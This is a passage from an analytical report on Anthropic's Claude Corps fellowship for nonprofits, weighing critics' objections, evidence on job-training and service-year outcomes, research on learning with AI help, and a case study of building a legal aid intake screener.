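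Varela's first question is who sets the rules for data. Nonprofits hold some of the most sensitive records, on rape and abuse, disability and homelessness, and much of this information isn't on the open web. Varela thinks nonprofits should have at least an equal say in how AI tools read and store it, and in whether companies may train models on it. The Claude Corps terms let each host decide what its fellow can see. That answers only part of her question, because she also asks what happens to a file after the AI tool has read it.

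She then asks how nonprofits can avoid depending on one supplier. Many already know the problem from their donor and client databases. A system that fits badly can stay in place for years because replacing it takes so much money and labor. Varela advises nonprofits to decide before accepting a gift whether and how they could later switch, how they will judge which company's tools suit them best, and what they will do when the free tools and staff are gone.

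The third question is about bargaining power. Varela asks whether nonprofits are "leaving money on the table". She argues that in return for their gifts, AI companies get data, knowledge and research they couldn't otherwise obtain. This could happen in Claude Corps. A fellow who spends a year at a housing organization learns where AI helps with inspection reports and where it fails. The host owns the finished tool, but the program's partners also learn what such organizations need, which is useful to a company that sells to them. If that knowledge is worth more than the gift, the nonprofit has made a bad deal without noticing.

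Varela would treat these gifts as an opening offer. She suggests three additions, none of which is in Claude Corps's published terms.

| Varela's proposal | What the company would give | Claude Corps as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Equity, stock and capacity grants | Financial assets, so that nonprofits share in the industry's growth | $10,000 in cash per host |
| Subsidized permanent jobs | Part of the salary of a fellow who stays on after the year | Anthropic encourages hosts to hire their fellows but offers no subsidy |
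| Community benefit and mitigation funds | Continuing payments for AI education, displaced workers and harm from data centers | No such fund, though Anthropic has pledged $200 million separately for work on displacement |

The permanent jobs would change the program most directly, because the person who built a tool would still be there when it broke. If every host hired its fellows and Anthropic paid half of each $85,000 salary for a second year, for example, Anthropic would spend about $42.5 million, a little over a quarter of its initial commitment. The equity proposal is more ambitious, since it would make a nonprofit a part-owner of the company whose tools it is trying to judge objectively. Varela would presumably answer that the sector's finances are precarious enough to justify it.

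A nonprofit with five staff can't negotiate much with a company valued at $965 billion, and Varela looks mainly to collective action. She wants federal and sector-wide standards for these gifts, written with help from nonprofits and the communities they serve. Independent Sector, a national association of nonprofits and foundations, has already announced an expert panel on the ethics of AI, and NTEN, which helps nonprofits use technology, offers sample policies. But Varela finds that nonprofits still have little guidance on whether to accept such gifts, when to negotiate, and how to avoid being locked in.

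Anthropic's launch came before any such standards existed. Several nonprofit technology executives told The NonProfit Times anonymously that the public announcement surprised them. Some were already working with Anthropic on other projects, and several had known that some kind of program was in development. If people that close to the company didn't know the launch was coming, the sector as a whole probably had little say in the terms.

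### The opponents

Bella DeVaan directs the Charity Reform Initiative at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organization, and has studied the donations of the ultra-rich. Her objection is about who decides what an AI company owes the public, so better terms for hosts wouldn't answer it.

She told Gamboa that she doubts AI companies would ever voluntarily give up enough profit to help everyone the technology affects. She also sees a conflict of interest, saying "the fox can't guard the henhouse." In her view, companies can't be responsible for regulating themselves or for defining their own "altruistic mandate", so the public has to do it.

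DeVaan wants stricter government regulation of AI companies, which Pope Leo XIV also called for in his encyclical on AI. She fears that without it, AI will create a permanent underclass of workers. She also wants governments to do their own research into AI's benefits and harms. Amodei agrees that someone must study the disruption and publish the findings, but DeVaan doesn't think the public should leave that to the companies causing the disruption.

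DeVaan's complaint would stand even if every fellow found a good job and every host kept its tools running for years, because Anthropic would still have decided how much to spend and whom to help. A larger program wouldn't resolve it either, unless the public had some power over the program's size and purpose.

People have raised similar doubts about other AI companies' giving. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the OpenAI Foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company and has no legal duty to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", referring to OpenAI's chief executive. Aguilar wasn't talking about Claude Corps, where two outside nonprofits handle the employment and the grants. But Anthropic leads the program's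 strategy, and Aguilar's underlying question about who holds a company's charity to account is close to DeVaan's.

A second criticism is that Claude Corps is a way to win customers. Reporters have sometimes conflated this with DeVaan's criticism. Fortune put her line about the fox at the end of its headline when it reprinted Gamboa's story as *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026). The same day, The Next Web's *Anthropic is spending $150 million to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits* credited Fortune with the point that Anthropic was training nonprofits "to depend on its own product". Gamboa's story doesn't contain that charge, and DeVaan's remarks in it are about regulation and public duty.

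The Next Web raises a commercial objection to Claude Corps. The program looks like AmeriCorps or Teach For America, which places new teachers in low-income schools, but it has a corporate sponsor and "a product at its centre". The fellows train on Claude, so the hosts will build their daily work around it, and that work will still depend on Anthropic after the fellows leave. The whole commitment is less than 0.02 percent of the company's valuation, a small price if it brings in a large group of long-term customers. The Next Web also calls the timing deliberate, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to look like the responsible company in its industry. Anthropic had submitted its draft filing ten days before the launch.

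On this reading, the fellows are something like a sales force. Software companies often pay staff to work alongside a new customer until the product becomes part of the customer's routine. A skeptic could find the same duties in the advertisement for fellows, where CodePath asks them to build with Claude, teach "the people around them to do the same", and leave behind something that keeps running. The makers would answer that any useful technical worker does these things, and that a tool nobody else could use would be of little help to a nonprofit.

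The Next Web acknowledges that most nonprofits lack the staff, budget and knowledge to adopt AI, and that the program reaches organizations that can't afford the kind of partnership Anthropic offers to large businesses. It doesn't conclude that nonprofits should stay away, and a reader could accept its whole account of Anthropic's motives and still advise a food bank to apply.

### Where they disagree

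It is possible to side with the makers on one point and with their critics on another. A fellow might have an excellent year, for instance, at a nonprofit that can't maintain the tools afterwards. The dispute comes down to four questions, each of which could have a different answer:

1. Does the year help fellows' careers? Anthropic and Ellison expect it to open doors, even for people without a degree. To know whether they are right, one would have to compare the fellows with similar people who spent the year doing something else.
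2. Do nonprofits gain a lasting ability to use AI? MyFriendBen is counting on skills that stay after the fellow goes. Varela's proposal for permanent jobs reflects the risk that the knowledge leaves with the person.
3. Does the program tie nonprofits to Anthropic? The Next Web thinks it will, while Varela thinks careful planning could prevent it. Much depends on switching costs, the money, time and retraining a host would need to move to another company's product.
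4. Is a company's own program an adequate answer to the disruption AI may cause? Amodei presents Claude Corps as one contribution among several, and DeVaan wants the public to decide what companies owe. Evidence about fellows and hosts can settle only part of this, because people can agree on every result and still disagree about who should have made the decisions.

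## Whether the year helps fellows' careers

Claude Corps is based on the claim that a paid year of AI work in a nonprofit helps a beginner's career more than what they would otherwise have done that year. Nobody can test this on the fellows yet, because the first 100 don't finish until October 2027. Even then, counting how many found good jobs won't show whether the year helped, because the selectors look for people who learn quickly and direct themselves, and many of them would have done well anyway.

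Without the fellowship, applicants would spend the year in very different ways. One might have finished community college and be working part-time in a shop while applying for jobs. Another might have a computing degree and a $75,000 offer from a company that trains and promotes its junior staff. The fellowship could be a big step up for the first person and a detour for the second, even though it pays more than the company's offer.

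The fellowship pays $85,000 for the year, so a fellow who would otherwise have earned $35,000 makes $50,000 more before tax. That may be reason enough to apply. But whether the year helps fellows' careers depends on the jobs and pay they get afterward.

### Trials of job training

The best evidence that a single year can raise a young person's earnings for a long time comes from a trial of Year Up, now Year Up United, which is also a Claude Corps host. Social Programs That Work, which reviews evaluations of social programs, describes the trial in its *Evidence Summary for Year Up's Original Model*. Researchers at eight urban sites randomly assigned 2,544 low-income people aged 18 to 24 to the program or a control group. All had finished high school or the equivalent, and none was working or studying full-time. In the seventh year afterward, the Year Up group earned an average of $8,251 (30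 percent) more than the control group, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking.

*Benefits that Last* (Fein and Dastrup, 2022) bases these long-term earnings results on quarterly wage records from a federal database. This makes them more reliable than most, because people who had done badly couldn't drop out of the data by ignoring a survey.

Year Up served people with more to gain than Claude Corps fellows have. Claude Corps has no income limit, and for Cohort 3 it wants applicants who have already built something that others used. Such people would probably earn more without any program than Year Up's control group did.

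Year Up trained people for information technology and finance, where workers were in high demand, and its original model ended with an internship, usually at a large company that might then hire the intern. A Claude Corps fellow has a real job from the start, but at an organization that may have no opening for them when the year ends.

The $8,251 gain in the trial was 30 percent, so the control group must have earned about $27,500 in that seventh year and the Year Up group just under $36,000. Even allowing for inflation, fellows will be paid roughly twice that during their year. Many could therefore take a pay cut when the fellowship ends and still be better off than if they had never joined.

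Other programs like Year Up have also worked. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomized trials of programs that train low-wage workers for a particular industry. These programs screen applicants, teach job skills and professional habits, and help with problems outside work. The programs raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent, and the gains lasted.

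Claude Corps shares many features with these programs, including the screening, the training and the mentor. One of the programs, WorkAdvance, served adults who were unemployed or earning low wages, according to the entry on *Employment and earnings effects of the WorkAdvance demonstration after seven years* by CLEAR, the US Labor Department's reviewer of employment research. Katz and colleagues found that WorkAdvance raised earnings by getting people into better-paid jobs in better-paying industries and occupations. That is less encouraging for Claude Corps, which places people in nonprofits, where few would choose to work for the pay.

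The kind of work a fellow does may matter more than the host's industry, though. A fellow who leaves a food bank as a capable junior builder of AI tools can take that skill to a hospital or an insurer, a move that will be harder for one who spent the year tidying spreadsheets and running lunchtime training sessions. Since hosts choose the projects, two fellows in the same cohort could finish with very different prospects.

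### What happened to people after a service year

Day to day, Claude Corps is more like national service than a training course. Since 2023, Maryland has run a similar program that places people with nonprofits, public agencies and businesses for nine and a half months. A host generally takes at least two members and gives each an on-site mentor. Members earn at least $15 an hour, plus $6,000 if they finish.

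For the *Maryland Corps / Service Year Option Impact Evaluation Report*, Dietz, Spreen and colleagues (2026) surveyed the first two classes about six months after they finished. They compared the alumni with people from a national household survey, matched on age, race, sex, education, family income and whether they had a job at the start. Of the alumni, 64.4 percent had jobs, against 55.7 percent of the comparison group, a difference that was statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level. Alumni with jobs earned an average of $26.79 an hour, against $22.29 for the comparison group, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

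Two problems weaken the employment result somewhat. First, only 324 alumni answered, a little under half. Second, the researchers counted alumni as employed if they answered "no" when asked whether they were unemployed, but counted people in the comparison group as employed only if they had held a paid job that week. A full-time student who wasn't looking for work could therefore count as employed in the first group but not in the second. The method also missed some alumni with jobs, since 14 said they were unemployed but also reported having a job. Still, the different definitions could account for part of the gap, which is less than nine points.

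The Maryland alumni were, however, more likely than similar people to be working and attending college at the same time (about 15 percent compared with 9 percent, a statistically significant difference). This matters for fellows without a degree because it suggests that a service year needn't take people away from education for good.

*Still Serving* (2008), which the Corporation for National and Community Service (the agency behind AmeriCorps) produced with the research firm Abt Associates, followed more than 1,700 people who joined AmeriCorps's main program in 1999–2000. It compared them with people who had called the AmeriCorps information line at about the same time but hadn't enrolled. Eight years later, 46 percent of the members worked in public service fields such as teaching, social work and government, against 33 percent of the callers. Among people from disadvantaged backgrounds,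 the gap was 20 percentage points.

This wasn't a randomized trial, and people who go through with a year of service may already want that kind of career. A second comparison deals with this a little better. It covered AmeriCorps's residential program, whose members live together and move between short projects, and the comparison group had also applied and qualified. The result was 43 percent against 37 percent, a difference that could be chance. Residential members also spent less time inside any one organization, so it's hard to tell whether the stricter comparison or the different experience explains the smaller gap.

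Almost all of the main program's effect came from government jobs. The share working for nonprofits was 24 percent for members and 23 percent for callers, which gives little support to hosts who hope Claude Corps will draw young people into nonprofit careers. The employment findings cover fields and sectors, not earnings. A former member may have wanted to become a teacher, but getting that job doesn't show that the year raised their pay.

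AmeriCorps (2024) reports that 82 percent of alumni called their service "a defining professional experience". According to Serve Washington, which promotes national service in Washington State, 42 percent found a job through an AmeriCorps connection. This suggests that contacts matter, but people who spent the year in an ordinary job would have made contacts too.

Serve Washington also cites a Tufts University study in which resumes that listed AmeriCorps were 7 percent more likely to get a callback. This is more relevant to fellows because it concerns how employers react. The advantage is small, even though employers have had since 1994 to get to know AmeriCorps. Claude Corps is new, but recruiters may notice it because it shares its name with a famous AI product.

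### CodePath's figures about its graduates

CodePath's results would be useful evidence if it were clear whom its graduates are compared with. In June, Ellison said that they earn 20 percent more and are eight times as likely to work at "the most competitive engineering organizations". CodePath has published several versions of these two figures, and they don't all measure the same thing.

The "eight times" figure goes back at least to *Reprogramming Higher Education*, CodePath's annual report for 2022, where it referred to landing a job at a Fortune 500 technology company and compared students with "their peers". An outsider can look up which companies are in the Fortune 500, but "the most competitive engineering organizations" could mean almost any list. Ellison doesn't say whether CodePath recalculated the figure or only reworded it. More recently, CodePath has made a different claim,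 that its students are three times more likely to land a tech job than the national average.

The "20 percent" figure has also changed meaning. On CodePath's *Make AI Work Inside Your Organization*, a page for prospective business partners, graduates are 20 percent more likely to land a tech role, and there is no mention of a 20 percent pay premium. The same page gives a median first-year salary of $95,000, "$20K above peers", which would put peers at $75,000 and the premium at about 27 percent. Elsewhere CodePath puts the gap at $20,000 to $30,000. With the same $95,000 salary, a $30,000 gap would be a premium of about 46 percent.

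Some of this may come from using different years or different groups of students. CodePath says the peers in its 2025 figures come from "traditional computer science programs", but it doesn't say which programs, or whether the two groups live in equally expensive cities. A graduate in San Francisco can earn far more than one in Ohio with the same skills.

A bigger problem than how CodePath defines its terms is that its published figures can't show how much its teaching helped its graduates, though it may well have helped a lot. Students who take extra programming courses are likely to be more determined than classmates who don't, and those who finish are likely to be more determined still. To separate the effect of the courses from that of determination, CodePath would have to compare its students with others who were equally determined at the start.

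### Learning while AI does part of the work

Fellows will spend most of the year building things with Claude, so it matters whether people learn less when AI does part of the task. Some of the evidence that they do comes from Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had never used a particular Python library. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen took part through its fellowship for researchers, which is separate from Claude Corps. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with the library. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask a chatbot for help, and it could give them complete, correct code.

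Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group also hadn't worked significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes deciding what to ask the AI.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

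| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
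| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, so some groups may have scored better partly because their programmers were more curious. But the pattern is plausible. The two people with the best average had AI write their code, much as the four in the top row did, and then worked to understand it.

Other researchers have found that AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. All of them then took a test without AI, and the students who had been allowed to use it while studying scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations). Across 14 other experiments,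 the average gain was similar, at 0.19 standard deviations.

The programmers may have lost and the students gained because their tasks differed, but their instructions differed too. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn the topic and that their performance would affect their earnings. It's reasonable to suspect that the instructions and pay mattered, although neither experiment tested this.

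In both studies, people who had AI do the work for them gained little lasting benefit. The few students who had AI write their essays turned in much better ones that day, but their advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without help. Contractor and Reyes explain this with a simple model in which a student's effort normally produces both a better essay and knowledge. If AI writes a good enough essay, its quality no longer depends on the student's effort, so the student tries less hard and learns less.

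A fellow is in much the same position. The host wants a working intake tool and may not care whether the fellow understands every line of it. CodePath wants fellows to finish real projects, which they will also show employers as a portfolio. When a fellow has three weeks left to deliver something, the quickest way is to let Claude do it.

Training can counter this. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered some learners toward using AI as a tutor, for instance by having it withhold answers. In four of the six, those learners did better on later tests. Fellows' five hours of weekly training could have the same effect if mentors ask them to explain how their tools work and where the tools fail, but probably won't if the sessions mostly cover new product features.

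Several other studies are less encouraging. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning. Those people then did worse on their own and gave up more readily than the others. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had chosen to use AI on logic puzzles later solved about 11 percent fewer per minute without it than those who hadn't. They may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with, so this result is weaker evidence that AI use caused the difference.

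*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is closer to a fellowship because it follows real practice over years. It covers 10,419 competitive programmers on the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. For most of them, signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower growth in skill. This wasn't true of people linked to the rosters of two elite contests that don't allow AI. The study can't establish cause either, but it fits the idea that people who already have solid skills can use AI without improving more slowly.

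Evidence from offices is similar. Contractor and Reyes summarize a trial by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This is discouraging for fellows, nearly all of whom are juniors. The registered plan for what appears to be the same trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, has participants repeat the tasks after three months, far longer than most of these experiments last.

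But inexperience isn't always a handicap. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which adults with less education kept some of their gains after they no longer had the AI. Daniel Schwarcz, interviewed for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, described a randomized trial in which law students who used AI early in a task did better later, when they worked without it. He was more worried about using AI to revise legal analysis.

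These experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't, which limits how well they apply to Claude Corps, because a fellow would probably use plenty of AI if they spent the year elsewhere. A young office worker who teaches themselves to use a chatbot, with no mentor and no time set aside for training, faces the same temptation to hand all their work to it. The fellowship could therefore be the better place to learn, even if AI slows learning in both settings.

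An exam without AI is also a harsh test of someone who will have it at work. A fellow who had never programmed wouldn't master a Python library unaided in 35 minutes, but with Claude they can build something a caseworker uses. They still need to be able to notice when Claude is wrong, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind in finding errors. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which users don't need to ask as many questions as they would a chatbot. Fellows learn to use Claude Code, one of these agents, in their first two weeks.

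A finished tool won't reveal much about what the fellow who built it learned. Two fellows could deliver equally good dashboards, but only one might be able to fix hers when it breaks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the general point that records of how people use AI are much better evidence of people applying existing skills than of people gaining new ones.

### How long the skills stay useful

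The tools fellows learn will keep changing. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. At that pace, it would increase about tenfold during a twelve-month fellowship.

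One of the first fellows might spend the winter learning to connect Claude to a client database reliably. By the following autumn, a caseworker might be able to get the same result by asking for it in one sentence. Skills tied to the quirks of today's models, including many tricks for writing prompts, are likely to go out of date first.

Other things a fellow learns should keep their value longer, such as working out what a team needs, testing whether a tool makes dangerous mistakes, and persuading a skeptical colleague to try it. This is a reasonable guess, but the organizers still treat the question as open. Ellison lists "what skills hold durable value in the AI era" among the questions that CodePath and Anthropic's joint research is meant to answer.

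Employers who badly want a skill may still not pay extra for it if most applicants have it. CodePath's own publicity includes the remark that AI fluency "has moved from a differentiator to a foundational skill", at least in engineering teams. If that's right, fellows will need their AI skills to get hired but may not earn more for having them. Many other applicants will also know how to use Claude well, so a fellow will have something rarer to offer if they can also explain how a housing charity inspects apartments and what went wrong the first time an AI summarized the reports.

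CodePath seems to expect businesses to pay for people like the fellows. On its page for business partners, it says it is developing a way to place "AI-native technical talent" inside organizations. Such placements would be an obvious next job for some former fellows. But so far CodePath is only inviting organizations to be among the first to explore the idea, which doesn't show that employers will pay. The overall supply of entry-level jobs will matter at least as much to fellows' careers.

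### After the twelfth month

Anthropic lets each host decide whether to hire its fellow after the year, so a job isn't guaranteed. This may matter more to fellows without a degree, who lack that credential when applying elsewhere. AmeriCorps members who completed a full-time year in the 1999–2000 program earned $4,725 toward college or student loans. Claude Corps' published terms include no such award, though a careful fellow could save more than that from the salary.

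Hosts in other programs often hire the people they have trained. A phone survey in Arizona by the Morrison Institute, a research center at Arizona State University, found that 57.8 percent of the organizations had hired AmeriCorps members from their own sites. Some had created new positions for them. The figure is a share of organizations, not of members, so an organization that hosted ten people and hired one would be included.

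Claude Corps hosts will find it harder than AmeriCorps hosts to keep their fellows after the year ends. AmeriCorps members live on a modest allowance, so an ordinary nonprofit salary is a raise. To keep a Claude Corps fellow at the same pay, a host has to find $85,000 a year, or about $106,000 if benefits and payroll taxes add a quarter. At a small organization, that salary could be more than the director earns. If the host offered $60,000 instead, the fellow would have to decide whether to take a $25,000 pay cut to continue the work.

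Fellows who want to stay on at their nonprofit would do well to bring it up long before the last month. A nonprofit usually has to put a new job in next year's budget or find a donor to fund it, and either can take most of a year. Fellows in Cohort 3 have another reason to start early, because 600 of them will finish together in August 2028 with the same training and similar projects on their resumes.

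## Whether nonprofits gain a lasting ability to use AI

When a fellow leaves, the host keeps the tools the fellow built and whatever colleagues learned. CodePath has promised projects that are still running six months later, and hosts such as MyFriendBen are counting on the skills staying in the organization. Neither is easy to guarantee, because software needs maintenance and the colleagues who learned to use it may also leave.

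### Where nonprofits start

Most nonprofits already use AI, but few have made it part of how they work. In spring 2025, the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group that advises donors, surveyed 451 nonprofits (Smith Arrillaga, Grundhoefer and Im, 2025, *AI With Purpose*). Almost two-thirds used AI. Among those that did, 84 percent used it for communications, 63 percent for internal productivity and 61 percent for fundraising. Typical uses were drafting emails, summarizing meetings and polishing grant applications. Seventeen percent of the nonprofits' leaders said nobody on their staff had a solid understanding of AI, and another 45 percent said only a few people did.

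A larger survey in 2026 found that little of this had become routine. *Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 917 nonprofit leaders and staff surveyed by NTEN and the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits. Of the 722 who answered the question, 4 percent said AI was meaningfully integrated into their organization's work. Only 38 percent of organizations had written guidance on using AI safely, 8 percent had a formal plan for the next year or two, and 69 percent had no funding for AI.

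In the same survey, the most common barrier was a lack of staff capacity or time to learn (34 percent), followed by a lack of clear policies or strategy (29 percent) and cost (27 percent). That order favors a fellowship over a discount, since a fellow adds staff time and a discount only lowers the cost, although the added time ends after twelve months.

Virtuous, which sells software to nonprofits, found even wider use and a similar gap when it surveyed 346 nonprofits for *The 2026 Nonprofit AI Adoption Report* (2026). According to NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofit AI Adoption Hits 92%, But Only 7% See Major Impact*, 81 percent used AI individually and ad hoc, and 4 percent had documented workflows that someone else could repeat. Most of these organizations therefore lose the knowledge when the person who has it leaves. A host would have the same problem if its fellow built everything alone.

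### Building an intake screener

One project Anthropic suggests to hosts is an intake screener for a legal aid clinic, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes. The screener would route callers by the type of problem they have. Several groups have built similar tools, and their experience suggests what a fellow would face.

The fellow first has to find out where callers get stuck. At the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California, callers could wait on hold for an hour or more at busy times. Each intake interview then took 20 to 30 minutes, and staff had to apply more than 30 eligibility rules. According to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025), the students who worked with the society first considered a tool to help tenants reopen eviction cases they had lost by default. They decided it was too risky for a first project, because a tenant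 could lose their home over a bad court filing. They chose a tool for the intake interview instead, and left every decision about who gets help to the staff.

Next, the fellow needs examples of real requests. *That's So FETCH* (Steenhuis, 2025) used 419 requests that the Oregon State Bar supplied from its lawyer referral service. Bar staff had already sorted them by legal problem and then anonymized them. A small clinic may not have records prepared this way. Student teams in a later Stanford class invented sample clients when they couldn't get real data, but *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) found that many of these were too generic to stand in for the people who would use the tools.

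Building a first version is now fairly quick. Most of the students in that class had never built an AI tool, yet all five teams put a working prototype online within weeks. This supports at least part of Ellison's claim about what beginners can do.

A sensible screener would use ordinary rules for simple questions, such as which county the caller lives in, and a language model to interpret the caller's story. When one of the Stanford teams used rules alone, matching patterns in the text to find legal defects in eviction notices, accuracy stalled at around 20 percent. The team got more promising results from a language model that had to support each finding with a quote from the notice.

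Steenhuis's classifier, FETCH, sends the person's description to three inexpensive language models, along with a list of 244 legal categories. A keyword matcher and an older classification program also suggest categories. FETCH adds up the votes, giving more weight to methods that have done better in the past, and shows the person the top two results. If the description is too vague, the person gets up to three further questions. For example, someone who writes "I am getting kicked out" gets questions about whether this is an eviction.

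| Method | Score on 419 requests | Estimated model cost for 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 88% | $6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 87% | $13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | $84 |
| GPT-5 | 97% | $327 |
| FETCH (the first three models, keywords and the older program) | 97% | about $103 |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The low prices suggest that a fellow's $2,500 in credits would easily cover routing short written requests, even if Claude cost several times as much. A full telephone interview would use far more credits. The housing hotline one Stanford team worked on requires more than 100 questions, in English and Spanish.

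Testing takes longer than building, and the FETCH result shows why. Steenhuis gave full credit if either of FETCH's two suggestions matched the staff's label and half credit if only the broad legal field was right, so the 97 percent score is not the share of requests for which FETCH named the exact problem. For about 300 of the requests, the staff had recorded only one of 15 broad fields. Steenhuis blamed four of FETCH's 11 misses on mistakes in the staff's labels and classed only two as clear errors by the AI.

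Before the fellow leaves, the staff have to learn when to trust the screener and how to change it. Staff in San Bernardino asked for summaries that fit their existing case software, so that nobody had to type everything twice. Stanford Legal Design Lab recommended also giving them the full transcript, so they could check a summary that looked wrong. Staff also need to be able to update the tool without a programmer. For example, the fellow could keep the income limits and the list of counties in a spreadsheet instead of in the code.

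### When a caller ends up in the wrong place

Suppose a woman calls to say that her partner has changed the locks. The screener classifies this as a housing problem and puts her in the queue for next week's eviction clinic. But she is fleeing abuse and needs a protective order that day. An experienced intake worker would probably have asked whether she was safe. A well-built screener would include that question too, but only if the fellow had thought of the case and tested it.

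Even a low error rate affects many people at a busy organization. The Virginia Legal Aid Society, which also uses FETCH, takes about 18,000 calls a year. If FETCH erred as often there as it did on the Oregon requests, about 470 callers a year would get the wrong suggestions, or about 86 counting only the clear errors. Some would lose only a little time, but others could miss a court deadline. Human workers also misroute callers, and Steenhuis didn't measure how often, so FETCH could still be an improvement.

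A small test can miss a dangerous fault. The San Bernardino students tested their screener on 16 invented cases, and it never rejected anyone who was eligible. But a tool that rejected one eligible person in ten would still pass a test of 16 eligible people almost one time in five. The screener did miss some secondary problems. In one case, it focused on the eviction and didn't highlight the mold in the apartment, which might have given the tenant a separate claim.

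Some errors are hard to notice because the output looks fine. Another Stanford team built a chatbot that interviewed disabled tenants and drafted letters asking landlords for accommodations. In a long conversation, it could lose a detail the tenant had mentioned early on, such as a request to keep an emotional support animal, and write a polished letter without it. To prevent this, the team had the system save each key fact as it came up and write the letter from that record.

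During the year, the fellow can fix such problems as staff report them. Afterward, the host must maintain the tool, and Anthropic advises hosts to plan for this early. Stanford Legal Design Lab says the organization using the tool is also responsible for the tool's mistakes. A clinic therefore needs to name someone to read a sample of the transcripts, and it should do so while the fellow is still there to train them.

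The screener could start making mistakes within months of a fellow's departure. Legal aid groups often base their income limits on the federal poverty guidelines, which the government updates every January. The 2028 figures will come out about three months after the first cohort's fellows leave. If nobody enters the new figures, the screener will keep applying the old limits without producing an error message, and it may flag people as over the limit when they now qualify.

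AI companies also change their products. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5 models no longer provide a measure of how confident the model is in each word. A screening tool that relied on this measure to decide when to involve a person would need new code after an upgrade.

Hagan and Al Haider report that none of the five Stanford tools was ready for wide release after about six months. The students had other classes, while a fellow works full-time for most of a year. But the students worked in teams with mixed skills, and their teachers had spent the previous autumn defining the projects with legal aid groups. One dependable screener looks like a reasonable goal for a fellow's year. If the host also expects a donor dashboard and a grant-writing assistant, all three may remain prototypes.

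### What AI has changed in similar work

Choosing the right category may not get anyone help sooner, and Steenhuis didn't study what happened to people after FETCH sorted their requests. In San Bernardino, interviews with the AI took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with about 15 for a typical phone intake, but testers played the clients. Someone facing eviction who types slowly on a phone might need much longer.

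The data on tools already in public use mostly measure activity. Stanford Legal Design Lab reports that Legal Aid of North Carolina's chatbot held more than 21,000 conversations in its first year, but that count doesn't show how many users solved their problem. LawNext's *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) reported that the organization was also testing an AI voice agent that takes initial calls around the clock in several languages. About 300,000 people a year ask the organization for help, so even a modest improvement could reach many of them.

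People may not use a new tool the way its builders expect. The legal technology company Paladin describes several projects in *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way*, and the organizers in Oregon noted that many people still instinctively call instead of going online. A legal aid project in Mid-Missouri lets people correct the AI when it misunderstands their problem, which could catch some errors that staff would miss.

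In the NTEN and Bridgespan survey, 59 percent of US respondents said AI had improved staff time or efficiency over the past year, but only 28 percent said it had increased the reach or scale of their services. Outside the United States, the figures were 72 and 42 percent, though only 60 people answered. These figures are respondents' opinions, but the gap is believable because an hour saved on a grant report doesn't produce another client appointment unless someone reorganizes the work.

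Case studies usually describe larger gains. In Anthropic's *Mercy Corps on what AI makes possible in humanitarian work* (2026), a customer story published to promote Claude, 98 percent of pilot users at the aid organization reported faster workflows. Anthropic doesn't say how many people were in the pilot. A research design that Mercy Corps estimated would take 280 hours without AI took about 20. In an earlier promotional post, Anthropic shared a best-case figure from the research group IDinsight, which reported working up to 16 times faster with Claude.

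Other savings look smaller when divided among the staff. Community Rebuilders, a housing nonprofit in Michigan, told Wong and colleagues that Microsoft's AI assistant saved it more than 15 hours a week during its fundraising season. It gave the assistant to about 60 people, so each saved roughly 15 minutes a week on average. The time was still useful, because the organization spent it calling major donors, but a saving that small wouldn't change a caseworker's week much.

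These results show that AI can sort requests accurately and that many staff believe it saves them time. But none of them comes from a trial that assigned some offices or clients to AI and others to the usual service, so they don't show how much AI would help a typical host's clients.

### What temporary builders leave behind

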